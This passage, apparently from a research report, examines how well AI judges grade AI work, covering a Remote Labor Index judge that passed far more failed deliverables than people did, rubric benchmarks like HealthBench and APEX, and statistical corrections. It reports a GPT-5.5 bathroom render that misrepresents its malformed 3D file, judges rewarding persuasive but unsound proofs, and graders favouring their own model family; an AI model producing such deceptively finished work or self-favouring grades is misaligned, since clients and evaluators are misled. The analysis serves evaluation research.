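This judge was an AI agent, more capable than one that reads converted files. It opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center tuned it on four older systems: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. People had accepted 3.3% of these systems' work overall, so the Center adjusted a single threshold until the judge accepted about the same share. It then ran the judge on two newer models.

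| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older systems, used for tuning | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

These figures set a minimum for how often the judge passed bad work. Out of 240 projects, people accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's deliverables and rejected 225, while the judge accepted 43. Even if those 43 included all 15 that people accepted, the judge wrongly passed the other 28, or 12.4% of the 225 that people rejected. The true number is higher if the judge rejected any of the 15. For Opus 4.8 the minimum is 25 of 220, or 11.4%.

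A judge that wrongly accepts 12% of failed projects is too inaccurate for a benchmark that almost every model fails. A model that failed all 240 projects would still score about 12%, roughly twice the score human graders gave GPT-5.5. At most 15 of the judge's 43 acceptances, about a third, were correct. The same judge could be tolerable on an easier benchmark. If a model deserved to pass 80% of projects, the judge's wrongful acceptances would add at most 2.5 points to its score, because there would be few failures to misjudge.

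Subtracting a fixed 12 points would not correct the scores, because the judge's error rate differed between systems. On the older systems, the judge accepted only about 3% of all deliverables, so its rate of wrong acceptances was at most about 3%. For GPT-5.5, that rate was at least four times as high. Tuning had also matched only the overall share of deliverables that the judge and people accepted, and those shares can be equal even when the judge and people accept different projects. The Center could have chosen a stricter threshold for the new models, but only after people had graded them.

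The Center's explanation is that inspecting these projects takes the same computer skills that AI agents lack when they do the work. One project asks for a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan and site photographs. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive bathroom picture, but it came from an image generator, and the actual 3D file contains crude, untextured and malformed shapes. Anyone who opens the file can see that the picture doesn't show those shapes, but a judge that looks only at the picture would miss the mismatch. The Center offers this as an illustration and does not report how its judge ruled on the project.

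The way the newer models worked may have made things worse. The Center now pairs each worker agent with an AI critic, which inspects the deliverable and sends it back until it approves the work or the budget runs out. This improves the work, but an AI judge may well miss the same faults the AI critic missed. In a similar experiment on GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 choose the best of four deliverables and relied on people to measure the improvement. If they had used their GPT-5-based grader, much the same model would have both selected the work and marked it.

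The judge did better at ranking the systems. Its order had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human order, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The Center concludes that such a judge is useful for tracking relative progress, but the evidence is thin because the Center names only six systems and two of them were well ahead of the rest. The judge also got the sizes of the gaps wrong. It put Opus 4.8 two projects ahead of GPT-5.5, while people put it five ahead, and it greatly exaggerated the lead of both over the older systems.

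Model graders have also been too generous with mathematical proofs, which don't require them to open difficult files. For QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues gave seven AI judges the same university-level proofs that their experts had graded, along with marking criteria that experts had refined for each problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges' average scores exceeded the experts' by up to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. By the same arithmetic as before, it must have passed at least about 70% of the proofs that the experts failed.

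Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges such as Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes rewarded persuasive writing that lacked sound logic. They also warn that a model that solves problems well may not grade solutions well. Newer models have overtaken all four judges, and some may grade proofs much better, but the Center's judge, a frontier agent in mid-2026, still overrated the newest work.

### Better results on written answers

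The most favourable comparison comes from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of prompting a model to mark written work. The simplest method, a single prompt containing the instructions, the experts' marking criteria and the answer, worked best. They measured a grader's error as the average distance between its score and the expert score, as a share of the marking scale. Part of the study compared how closely GPT-4.1 and people with no special expertise matched the expert marks.

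Three administrative assistants marked 141 school essays between them. GPT-4.1 had an average error of about 13% across the benchmark's essays, compared with 16% for the assistants. Three research assistants with at most introductory biology marked 48 answers about laboratory techniques. In biology, the error was 12% for the model and 19% for the research assistants. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, the model's advantage was 3 percentage points on the essays and 1.5 on the biology answers. Only the advantage on the essays was statistically significant.

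An assistant took about five hours to mark 47 essays, which cost $300 at $60 an hour. GPT-4.1 marked the same number in ten seconds for 19 cents. Marking the biology answers cost $240 per person and 16 cents with the model. The model was about 1,500 times cheaper in both cases, and it would still be about 400 times cheaper than online workers paid $16 an hour.

The human graders in this comparison were not experts, so the study supports replacing a general-purpose crowd worker with a model when experts have already written good marking criteria. Someone running GDPval wants to replace a lawyer or a nurse, which is a much harder test. The study's answers were also plain text, with no slide decks or 3D files to inspect, and each benchmark had only three human graders. Dev and colleagues describe this part of their work as a small pilot and advise benchmark builders to check their graders against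 experts before using them.

Elaborate prompts can make a model grader less accurate. Dev and colleagues also tried having a model rewrite the marking instructions, breaking the criteria into a weighted hierarchy, and tuning the prompt automatically on synthetic examples. On HarmBench, which tests whether models go along with harmful requests, automatic tuning raised GPT-4.1's error from about 10% of the scale to 47%. The researchers suspect the tuned prompts fitted the synthetic examples too closely. A more complicated grader therefore needs its own check against expert marks, even if the simple version has already passed one.

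Business analysis is closer to the work in GDPval. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 615 questions from business school cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, marks each answer against a checklist derived from the instructor's solution. To test the system, three people trained in grading business cases each wrote a checklist and marked the answers before seeing the automated version.

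The human and automated scores had a moderate Spearman correlation of 0.54, based on only ten answers that all three people had marked. If those answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.9, which is consistent with anything from no correlation to a very strong one.

Patel and colleagues say that agreement between the judge and the people was close to agreement among the people. They base this on a different measure, the share of paired scores within ten percentage points of each other. That share was 40% for pairs of a person and the judge, and 46.7% for pairs of people. Three people marking ten answers give 30 pairs of each kind, so the difference is two pairs. Agreement among the people was also a low standard, since more than half of their pairs differed by over ten points. On one answer, their scores ranged from 0 to 100%.

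The judge's scores were again too high, this time by 6.4 points on average, but it seemed reliable for comparing models. Patel and colleagues had two other small judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, re-mark the three main models' answers, and all three judges ranked the models in the same order. On single questions, two judges gave the same ranking only 35% of the time. The overall order was stable because it averaged over hundreds of questions, so it doesn't show that a verdict on any one answer is reliable.

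### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is a model grader's tendency to favour work from its own model or model family. It matters most when a developer grades its own products, because the bias then helps the company that chose the grader. It can occur without any intention to cheat, since a model may give high scores to layout or phrasing that it tends to produce itself.

In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5-based grader agreed with experts less often on work from capable OpenAI models. Its agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other when it graded other developers' models. They connect this with earlier research in which models favoured their own answers. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the agreement formula ignores direction, so a grader that was too harsh on OpenAI's models would also lower agreement. Good work from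 any developer's model also lowers agreement, because it is harder to tell from the professional's.

A better test shows whether the grader overrates or underrates each model, by subtracting the experts' win rate from the grader's. Suppose a GPT-based grader gives OpenAI's models win rates 8 points higher than the experts do, and other companies' models win rates 3 points higher. The 3 points are general leniency, and the extra 5 suggest self-preference. The comparison should use models of similar quality, because graders may also be more lenient towards stronger work, as the Center's judge was.

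Swapping judges is a cheaper test that needs no experts. In the business benchmark, judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI ranked the models identically and nearly agreed on the relative gaps between them. The main judge was Google's, and it placed Google's model last. If the judges had strongly favoured their own companies' models, their results would have differed more. Artificial Analysis also checked its judges on Harvey LAB-AA and found minimal bias towards models from their own families. Both benchmarks use detailed checklists, which leave less room for taste than asking a judge which deliverable is better, so the bias could still be larger in GDPval-style comparisons.

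### What a panel of judges can and can't fix

Using judges from several developers limits how much one biased judge can affect the results. The GDPval-AA panel consists of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis picks one of them to judge each match and balances how often each model meets each judge, similar to the rotation that Zhu and colleagues recommend. On Harvey LAB-AA, all three judges mark every criterion and the score is the average of their marks. This triples the number of judgements but reduces the noise in each mark.

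If each GDPval-AA judge added 6 points to the win rate of its own company's models, their overall advantage would be about 2 points, because each judge handles about a third of the matches. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models would all receive this advantage, so it would mostly cancel out when they are compared with one another. Models from DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no judge on the panel, would still be at a disadvantage of about 2 points. Crowd-BT's allowance for mistaken verdicts wouldn't remove this disadvantage, because it treats a judge's mistakes as equally likely to help either side.

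If a task contains audio or video, Artificial Analysis sends the comparison to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which can process those files directly, instead of to a panel. A Google model therefore grades other Google models as well as their competitors. Readers who care about audio or video work should ask for those results separately, and ideally for a second opinion from people.

Like a human panel, a panel of models can't remove a bias that all its members share. Gonzalez and colleagues named four lenient judges, each from a different company. Averaging their reported figures gives an inflation of about 0.26 on a scale of 0 to 1, more than the best of the four produces alone.

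The judges on a panel may also share an incomplete view of the work. A picture of a spreadsheet shows the numbers but not the formulas behind them, and a rendered image of a bathroom doesn't show the 3D model it is supposed to come from. If the software that converts the files for the judges leaves out the formulas or the geometry, every judge misses them. A tester can catch some of these gaps by planting known faults, such as a total typed in by hand where the client asked for a formula, and counting how many the panel finds.

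## Spending expert time where it counts: rubrics and partial grading

Experts can share the grading with a model in two ways. They can write marking criteria for each task and have the model apply them, so the expert cost depends mainly on the number of tasks. Or they can grade a random sample of deliverables and use their grades to correct the model's grades on the rest, which still takes expert time for each new model being evaluated, but less than grading everything.

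### Writing the criteria once

An expert's grade for one model's floor plan can't be reused for the next model's, so direct grading needs experts again for every release. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions graded by people, lists this among its limitations. Over time, the organisation loses access to the original graders, and a new group would give different scores. A rubric records some of the original graders' judgement so that a model can apply it to later systems.

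If a rubric takes R expert hours per task, and direct grading takes D expert hours per task for each model, the rubric saves expert time when used on more than R/D models. GDPval uses three samples, three graders and about an hour per comparison, so D is about nine and the threshold is about R/9 models.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough upper figure for R. Its benchmark of 101 research questions has 2,593 criteria and took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per question. One person drafted each question and its rubric, a second returned them for revision until satisfied, and a third made the final changes. The total covers the whole benchmark, so the rubrics alone took less time. The table compares a 28-hour rubric with a 10-hour one.

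| Direct grading it replaces | Hours per task per model | Break-even, 10-hour rubric | Break-even, 28-hour rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval: 3 samples, 3 graders | 9 | 1.1 models | 3.1 models |
| 1 sample, 1 grader, 1 hour | 1 | 10 models | 28 models |
| Remote Labor Index: 3 graders, 11.4 minutes each | 0.57 | 18 models | 49 models |

Rubrics therefore look cheap compared with GDPval's grading, but a poor investment compared with the Index's, whose leaderboard has only 15 entries. The money also has to be spent up front. At 28 hours each, rubrics for the 220 open GDPval tasks would take about 6,200 hours, or $554,000 at $90 an hour. An organisation that tests every major release would recover that within months, but a company choosing between two models never would.

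One rubric can sometimes serve many tasks, which makes R very small. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) used a single 17-category rubric for every project. Two experts marked 40 student projects with it, settling their disagreements and adding detail to the instructions as they went. A model grader then marked 35 AI-written projects three times each. A single rubric works here because every project follows the same assignment, but tasks as different as a stage plot and a legal brief would need separate rubrics.

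### HealthBench and APEX

OpenAI's HealthBench is the largest of these efforts. According to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025), 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries developed the benchmark's 48,562 criteria, almost ten for each of its 5,000 health conversations. A model grader checks whether the tested system's reply meets each of the criteria for that conversation.

To validate the grader, OpenAI compared it with physicians on 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, usually two per case. The physicians ruled a criterion met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. HealthBench therefore uses macro F1, which scores the grader separately on "met" and "not met"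 and averages the two. A grader that always answered "met" would get about 0.44. GPT-4.1, the official grader, gets 0.709, and its agreement with physicians falls in the same range as their agreement with each other, 55% to 75%.

Other models do about as well. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B on the same data, compared with 0.672 for the physicians. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, a GPT-5.1 judge scored 0.78 when measured against one group of physicians and 0.74 against another, on 82,500 held-out decisions.

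These results are good evidence that a model can apply a written medical criterion about as well as a physician can. They cover only a small part of HealthBench, though, because most of its criteria each apply to only one conversation and aren't among the 34. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on these conversation-specific criteria. The gap between the two graders varied by type of criterion, so subtracting a constant couldn't remove it. Anyone who changes the grader therefore has to regrade all the old models. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by still using GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench.

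Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, partly because of how some questions were written. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. The effect explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but an hour spent clarifying a question helps with every model tested on it.

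APEX, from the expert-labour company Mercor, applies the same method to office work. *Introducing APEX* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025) describes the first version. About 100 experts started 300 cases in banking, law, consulting and medicine, and reviewers approved 200. The rubrics averaged 29 criteria. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extended version with 400 cases. The team removed excess criteria from the old cases and wrote shorter rubrics for the new ones, cutting the average to 15. They also replaced a panel of model judges with a single model judge, and the paper says the benchmark can now run again "with no marginal human work".

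In one of their published examples, the task is to calculate the returns from buying a European heating-supplies distributor and selling it later. One criterion requires the investors' net annual return in one scenario to be 29.79%, and any answer from 29.49% to 30.09% passes. An expert has to build the financial model once to find that number, but checking answers against it takes no financial knowledge.

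*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) went further and kept only the criteria essential to each task, about four for each of 480 tasks. Testing eight AI agents eight times each still produced about 125,000 grades, which would have taken people about 2,080 hours at one minute per grade. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the grading instead. To check its accuracy, experts graded 747 criteria without seeing its grades. It agreed with the experts on 98.5% of them, wrongly passing 7 of the 535 they failed and wrongly failing 4 of the 212 they passed. Gemini 3 Flash also tops the leaderboard it judges. It made one wrongful pass in 84 criteria when grading its own work, a rate similar to that for the other agents, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest bias.

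A judge's small errors add up when a deliverable must meet every criterion to pass. If the judge wrongly fails 1.9% of the criteria that a deliverable meets, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail about 7% of perfect deliverables with four criteria and about 25% of those with 15. An all-or-nothing score therefore needs either few criteria or a very accurate judge.

A score's meaning also depends on the scoring rule. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on an average task but completed only 24.0% of tasks. The original APEX reports the average share of criteria met, so GPT-5's 67% on the extended version doesn't mean two-thirds of its work was usable.

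Rubrics need testing too. Vidgen and colleagues tested 96 tasks by having experts who hadn't worked on them complete them from scratch. One in ten had a minor fault in the prompt, rubric or accompanying data. Each task took 1.37 hours on average, so the check took about 130 hours of work, which is little for a benchmark that involved 256 experts.

### What a rubric misses

Mazeika and colleagues dropped rubrics for the Remote Labor Index because work can pass a rubric even when no client would accept it. This also saved their graders the time of working through a long list of criteria.

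APEX mostly avoids this objection through its choice of tasks. In APEX-Agents, 422 of the 480 tasks require a message and 58 require a file. Brand and Burnham consider a model judge reasonable there because the criteria are relatively objective facts. That supports the APEX-Agents scores but provides little evidence on whether rubrics would work for a bathroom redesign.

Written work can meet a list of requirements without being good. Hughes and Alexander found that AI-written papers had the "right words" in their abstracts and discussions but conveyed little information. Their rubric detected this because it awarded up to four points for an abstract, rather than just credit for including one. The best model averaged 2.8. Partial credit brings back some of the expert's discretion, and some of the disagreement that comes with it. Hughes and Alexander validated their grader on the student projects,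 so its accuracy on AI-written papers is less certain.

Another approach combines a rubric with comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* has 91 tasks from four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks and containing many emails, spreadsheets and board papers. A model judge checks every deliverable against a rubric. Judges also compare pairs of deliverables twice, once for the depth of the analysis and once for professional presentation. Artificial Analysis then converts the rubric results into wins and losses in synthetic matches, so that it can combine them with the two sets of comparisons in one Elo rating.

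The comparisons can reward a clear chart or a well-argued memo that no criterion mentions. But three AI judges make all the comparisons, so their taste replaces the experts'. As in GDPval-AA, the models being tested are compared only with each other, so one could rank first on presentation while producing slides that no client would accept. The original objection was about professional standards, and only professionals can settle whether the winning work meets them.

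The rubric judge in AA-Briefcase also can't check citations against the source files, because it is given only the deliverable. Its instructions are to judge whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", so a precise reference to a page that says something else could pass. For its legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis added a separate check against the source documents. Work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination, meaning an invented fact that matters, now gets no credit. This check catches errors that the rubric's author did not anticipate, provided they contradict a document.

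### Grading a sample and correcting the rest

When the criteria won't fit on a list, experts can still judge whole deliverables, but fewer of them. A model grades everything, experts grade a random subset, and the difference between them on that subset corrects the overall score. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write the estimate as:

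score = average model grade on N deliverables + average of (expert grade − model grade) on n others

Suppose a model grader passes 60% of 900 deliverables. On another 100, chosen at random, it passes 62 and experts pass 50. The grader's pass rate on those 100 is 12 points too high, so the corrected score is 48%. The expert grades alone would give 50%. The corrected score is lower because the grader passed a larger share of the 100 than of the 900, which suggests that the 100 were slightly better.

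The estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is. Its precision depends on how closely the grader follows the experts:

variance = variance of model grades/N + variance of (expert grade − model grade)/n

Using a poor automated judge can give a less precise result than using none. The Center for AI Safety's judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 deliverables, while people accepted 15. Even if those 43 included all 15, the difference between the judge's verdicts and the human ones would have a variance of 0.103, compared with 0.059 for the human verdicts alone. A tester who applied the full correction would therefore need more human grades to reach the same precision than one who had no judge.

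The remedy is to give the model grades a weight between 0 and 1, according to how informative they are. With the best weight, the variance is:

(variance of expert grades/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

Here ρ is the correlation between expert and model grades. If model-graded deliverables are unlimited and free, N/(N + n) approaches 1, and the number of expert grades needed falls to 1 − ρ² times the original number. The table applies this to GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model, at one hour and $90 each.

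| Correlation with experts | Expert grades needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,980 | $178,000 |
| 0.3 | 1,802 | $162,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,485 | $134,000 |
| 0.7 | 1,010 | $91,000 |
| 0.9 | 376 | $34,000 |

OpenAI's grader for GDPval is near the top of this table. If wins and losses are equally common and its errors fall evenly on both, its 65.7% agreement with experts implies a correlation of about 0.31 and a saving of about 10%. Disagreement among experts also limits what any grader can save. With the error rates calculated earlier, even a perfect grader would have a correlation of about 0.64 with a single expert's verdict, for a saving of about 42%. These figures are rough because the formula treats all grades as independent, while GDPval has nine grades per task.

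The savings also depend on having extra deliverables to grade. If a tester has only 1,980 deliverables and experts grade 1,485 of them, the result will be less precise than if experts had graded them all. The extra deliverables should come from new tasks, because more samples from the same 220 tasks add little. OpenAI can use the 1,100 GDPval tasks outside the open set, but an outsider with only the 220 open tasks has no new ones to add.

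A tester also can't reuse the correction for the next model, because a judge's bias can vary between models. To illustrate this, Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to a multiple-choice exam as the answer key for a series of invented models, each strictly better than the last. Whenever a model corrected a mistake that GPT-4 also made, the new answer counted as wrong, so the ranking came out in reverse.

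*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate instead of subtracting an average difference. If a judge passes a share t of good work and a share f of bad work, the true score is (judge's score − f)/(t − f). But t and f have to be right for the model under test. The Center's judge accepted at most about 3% of bad work from older systems. Applying that rate to GPT-5.5, and assuming the judge accepted all good work, lowers the model's score from 17.9% to about 15%, still far above the 6.25% that people found.

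A random subset can also contain too few comparisons to break results down by profession. GDPval has 45 comparisons per occupation for each model, so a 10% sample leaves four or five. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) covers how to make and check such subgroup estimates. It shows mathematically that an adjusted measure of error is too low for estimates based only on expert grades and too high for estimates that use none. A tester who compares methods on the same small set of expert grades could therefore choose the wrong one.

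### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a model grader can save. It applies when expert and model grades are both pass or fail, the experts grade a random sample, and the estimate is unbiased and uses only the grades themselves. Under those conditions no method beats the weighted correction above. If, in addition,

0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with experts ≤ tested model's true score

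then ρ² is at most 0.5. Even unlimited model grades are then worth no more than doubling the number of expert grades.

For example, suppose a model's work is good 90% of the time and a judge agrees with experts 90% of the time. A judge that passed everything would also agree with them 90% of the time but provide no information, so a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any savings. The most useful judge with 90% agreement would fail all the bad work and make mistakes only on good work. Its ρ² would be 0.44, which would multiply the value of the expert grades by 1.8.

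Dorner and colleagues take the condition to describe testing at the frontier, where the new model is better than the judge. This assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task. Swapping the labels "pass" and "fail" doesn't change the agreement or the correlation, so the limit also covers models that usually fail. It applies to GPT-5.5, which failed 93.75% of the Index's projects, because the Center's judge agreed with people on at most 88% of them. The actual figures are worse than the limit, since the best possible ρ² is 0.31, which would save less than a third of the human grades.

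If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit rises in proportion, so a judge with half as many mistakes could at most quadruple the value of expert grades. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a definite verdict helps a little, but under a corresponding condition the weighted correction can still at most double that value.

In experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 used in place of human experts, it came close to two for some models but never exceeded it. The models tested are now old. The proof doesn't depend on which models a tester uses, but newer judges may meet its condition less often.

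A tester can escape the limit with a good rubric, which makes judging much easier than the task. An APEX-Agents judge only has to check whether a number falls within a range that an expert has already worked out. On the 747 criteria that experts checked, the correlation between judge and experts is about 0.96, so a tester would need only about 7% as many expert grades to estimate the share of criteria met. But those experts assess only whether the work meets the rubric's criteria, so their grades can't correct for a criterion that the rubric lacks.

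### Sending only the doubtful cases to experts

Experts who grade a random sample spend many hours on deliverables that are plainly good or bad. Letting the model grade these and refer the doubtful ones to people seems more efficient, but Dorner and colleagues warn that this can introduce a new bias if the model abstains more often on work of a certain quality.

Suppose a judge is confident about 80% of a model's deliverables and doubtful about 20%. It wrongly passes 5% of the confident group and 20% of the doubtful group, and makes no other mistakes. The model's score is therefore 8 points too high. If experts regrade only the doubtful cases, the score is still 4 points too high, because nobody has checked the confident group. If the tester instead measures the 20-point error on the doubtful cases and subtracts it from the overall score, the result is 12 points too low.

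The tester can correct this by drawing a random sample from each group and weighting each group's average error by its true share. For example, if experts graded half of the doubtful cases and a tenth of the confident ones, they would find errors of about 20 and 5 points, and the weighted average would be the correct 8. The tester has to set the sampling rates before looking at the grades, and every rate has to be above zero.

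Doing this brings a modest gain. For a fixed number of expert grades, the estimate is most precise when each group's share is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the judge's error in that group. In this example, about 69% of the expert grades should still go to the confident cases, because there are so many of them, and the tester would need about 12% fewer expert grades than with a simple random sample. Dorner and colleagues likewise found that, for frontier models, adding a judge to stratified sampling rarely cut the number of expert grades needed by more than half.

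Doubtful cases are also hard to find. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases physicians would disagree on, using features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, the best of these predictors ranked them correctly 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method based on the full text did no better than guessing. Physicians disagreed most about borderline replies, but the measure of borderline quality came from the physicians' own verdicts, so a tester couldn't use it to decide which cases to send them.

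A judge's confidence might be a better guide, but Borgohain and Mariathas didn't test it. Confidence is least likely to help with work that looks finished but isn't, such as GPT-5.5's bathroom redesign. A judge that saw only the picture would be confident, so an expert would see that project only if it fell in the random sample of confident cases.

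## Finding where a developer's interest can enter its own evaluation

Rubrics and sampling reduce the expert hours an evaluation needs, but someone still has to choose the tasks, set up the models and decide whether to publish the score. In a self-run evaluation, the company making these decisions also sells one of the models being tested. Most of these decisions have several defensible answers, so a developer can favor its own model without lying or even noticing. OpenAI made all of these decisions for GDPval and documented many of them.

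| Step | What the developer decides | Record that could reveal a tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Which work to include and how fully to describe it | The tasks, plus the rejected ones with reasons |
| Human baseline | Whose work the models must beat | The professionals' deliverables |
| Elicitation | Tools, prompts and computing budget for each model | Settings for every model, including rivals |
| Expert graders | Whom to hire and what to tell them | The instructions and individual verdicts |
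| Model grader | Which model grades, and who can use it | Its verdicts beside the experts', by developer |
| Attempts | How many versions and runs to test | A log of every run |
| Publication | Which results to release, when and in what form | A plan that predates the results |

### Choosing the tasks

OpenAI used its own models twice when choosing GDPval's tasks. GPT-4o classified parts of each occupation as digital or not, which determined which occupations qualified. OpenAI models then screened every task the experts submitted and flagged any that didn't fit the occupation, lacked files or seemed too simple, such as those needing only five minutes of work. Patwardhan and colleagues told the experts to treat these flags as suggestions, and the models couldn't change a task.

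This screening could raise or lower OpenAI's scores. If the models flagged tasks that were easy for them, and experts dropped those tasks or made them harder, the scores would fall. If the models flagged requests they couldn't interpret, the scores would rise, because OpenAI's models would probably have failed those tasks. The rejected tasks and the models' comments on them would show which effect was larger.

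The mix of file types affects the ranking too. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led. A benchmark with more text and fewer slide decks would therefore have helped OpenAI. However, OpenAI chose occupations by a published rule based on GDP and wages, which left it less room to pick work that suited its models.

Another choice was to give the models detailed instructions. Graders rated 89% of the open tasks as well specified. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing hints such as where to find a figure in the reference files, and GPT-5 did worse. The published win rates therefore reflect unusually clear instructions, which probably help every AI system in the comparison with the professionals.

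OpenAI is inviting its own customers to contribute tasks for a future round. These customers know what real work looks like, but they chose to buy OpenAI's products, so their tasks may resemble work that its models already do well.

OpenAI also holds all 1,320 tasks and the graders' written reasons for their verdicts, which would make excellent training material. Other developers can train on only the 220 open tasks. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much such material can help on a different benchmark, Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Nothing in the published record shows that OpenAI trained a model on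 GDPval.

### Setting the human baseline

Every model scores better when it is compared with weaker professionals. Suppose a model wins half its comparisons with GDPval's professionals, and a typical worker in the same occupation would win only 40% against the same professionals. Under the Bradley–Terry method described earlier, the model would beat the typical worker 60% of the time. The developer could report either 50% or 60% as performance against "a human professional".

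OpenAI set a demanding baseline by hiring experienced professionals. They may have put less effort into the benchmark than into their usual work, because they didn't risk losing a client, though Patwardhan and colleagues based the tasks on real work and had reviewers check them.

An outsider can now test this directly, because the professionals' deliverables for GDPval's open tasks are public, according to the GDPval guide for EvalScope, an open-source testing tool. A sceptic could hire a few accountants to check the quality of the original accountants' work, which would cost far less than regrading the models.

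### Running its own models and its rivals'

*Elicitation* means the prompts, tools, computing budget and software that a tester uses to bring out a model's best performance. A developer knows its own model well and has less reason to spend weeks improving the elicitation for a competitor's.

OpenAI gave its own models web search, a tool for running code and many preinstalled software packages. It ran Claude through Anthropic's public interface to include a new feature for creating files. That was a reasonable way to let Claude do well, and Claude came first, so the setup can't have severely handicapped it. But the two developers' models worked under different conditions, and a common setup could have made Claude's lead larger or smaller.

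The paper's note on these settings gives no similar detail for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4. Both often failed to deliver promised files. That may be a weakness of the models, or they may have lacked a tool needed to produce the files. Readers can't tell which without the settings.

Patwardhan and colleagues also wrote a prompt to fix GPT-5's formatting errors and measured its effect. The prompt banned a type of hyphen that displays badly on some computers and required the model to check an image of every page before submitting. The share of runs in which the model inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had appeared in over half of its PDFs, disappeared. Serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points.

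OpenAI reported this as a separate experiment, so readers can see the effect. If a developer used such a prompt only for its own model and didn't mention it, readers would credit the five-point gain to the model. That gain is larger than the ±3.9-point margin estimated earlier for GDPval's design.

Prompts also affect scores on simpler tests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the Chinese model on mathematics using a prompt from its developer. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower.

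### Instructing the graders

Claude's strength on GDPval was presentation, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Graders could reasonably have been told to put accuracy first, which might have narrowed or removed Claude's lead, or to judge as a busy client would, which might have widened it.

The public rubrics contain similar choices. For one auditing task, the rubric reproduced by EvalScope gives two points for a correctly named Excel workbook and five for overall formatting and style. A tester who uses these rubrics with a different model grader avoids the original grader's biases but still applies the same point weights.

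OpenAI also paid the graders, who might want to please the company. Blinding limits this risk, though the stylistic clues mentioned earlier may have let graders identify some models.

### Controlling the model grader

OpenAI offered outsiders a free model grader based on GPT-5, which may favor its own outputs. OpenAI also controlled the grading, since testers had to run the 220 tasks, upload the results to a public website and ask OpenAI to grade them.

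In October 2025, the maintainers of Inspect Evals, an open collection of tests hosted by Britain's AI Security Institute, ran GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting. OpenAI's grader gave it 47.3%, with a margin of ±6.2 points. OpenAI's official figure for the same setting, counting wins and ties, was 34.6%, which is almost 13 points lower and well outside that margin.

The outsiders' score for GPT-5 was higher than OpenAI's own, the opposite of what a reader suspicious of OpenAI might expect. This may be partly because a GPT-5-based grader was grading GPT-5, and partly because the outsiders used different tools for running code. Whatever the reason, OpenAI based its headline results on expert grading when its own model grader would apparently have given GPT-5 a much better score. That is good evidence that OpenAI wasn't simply choosing the most flattering method.

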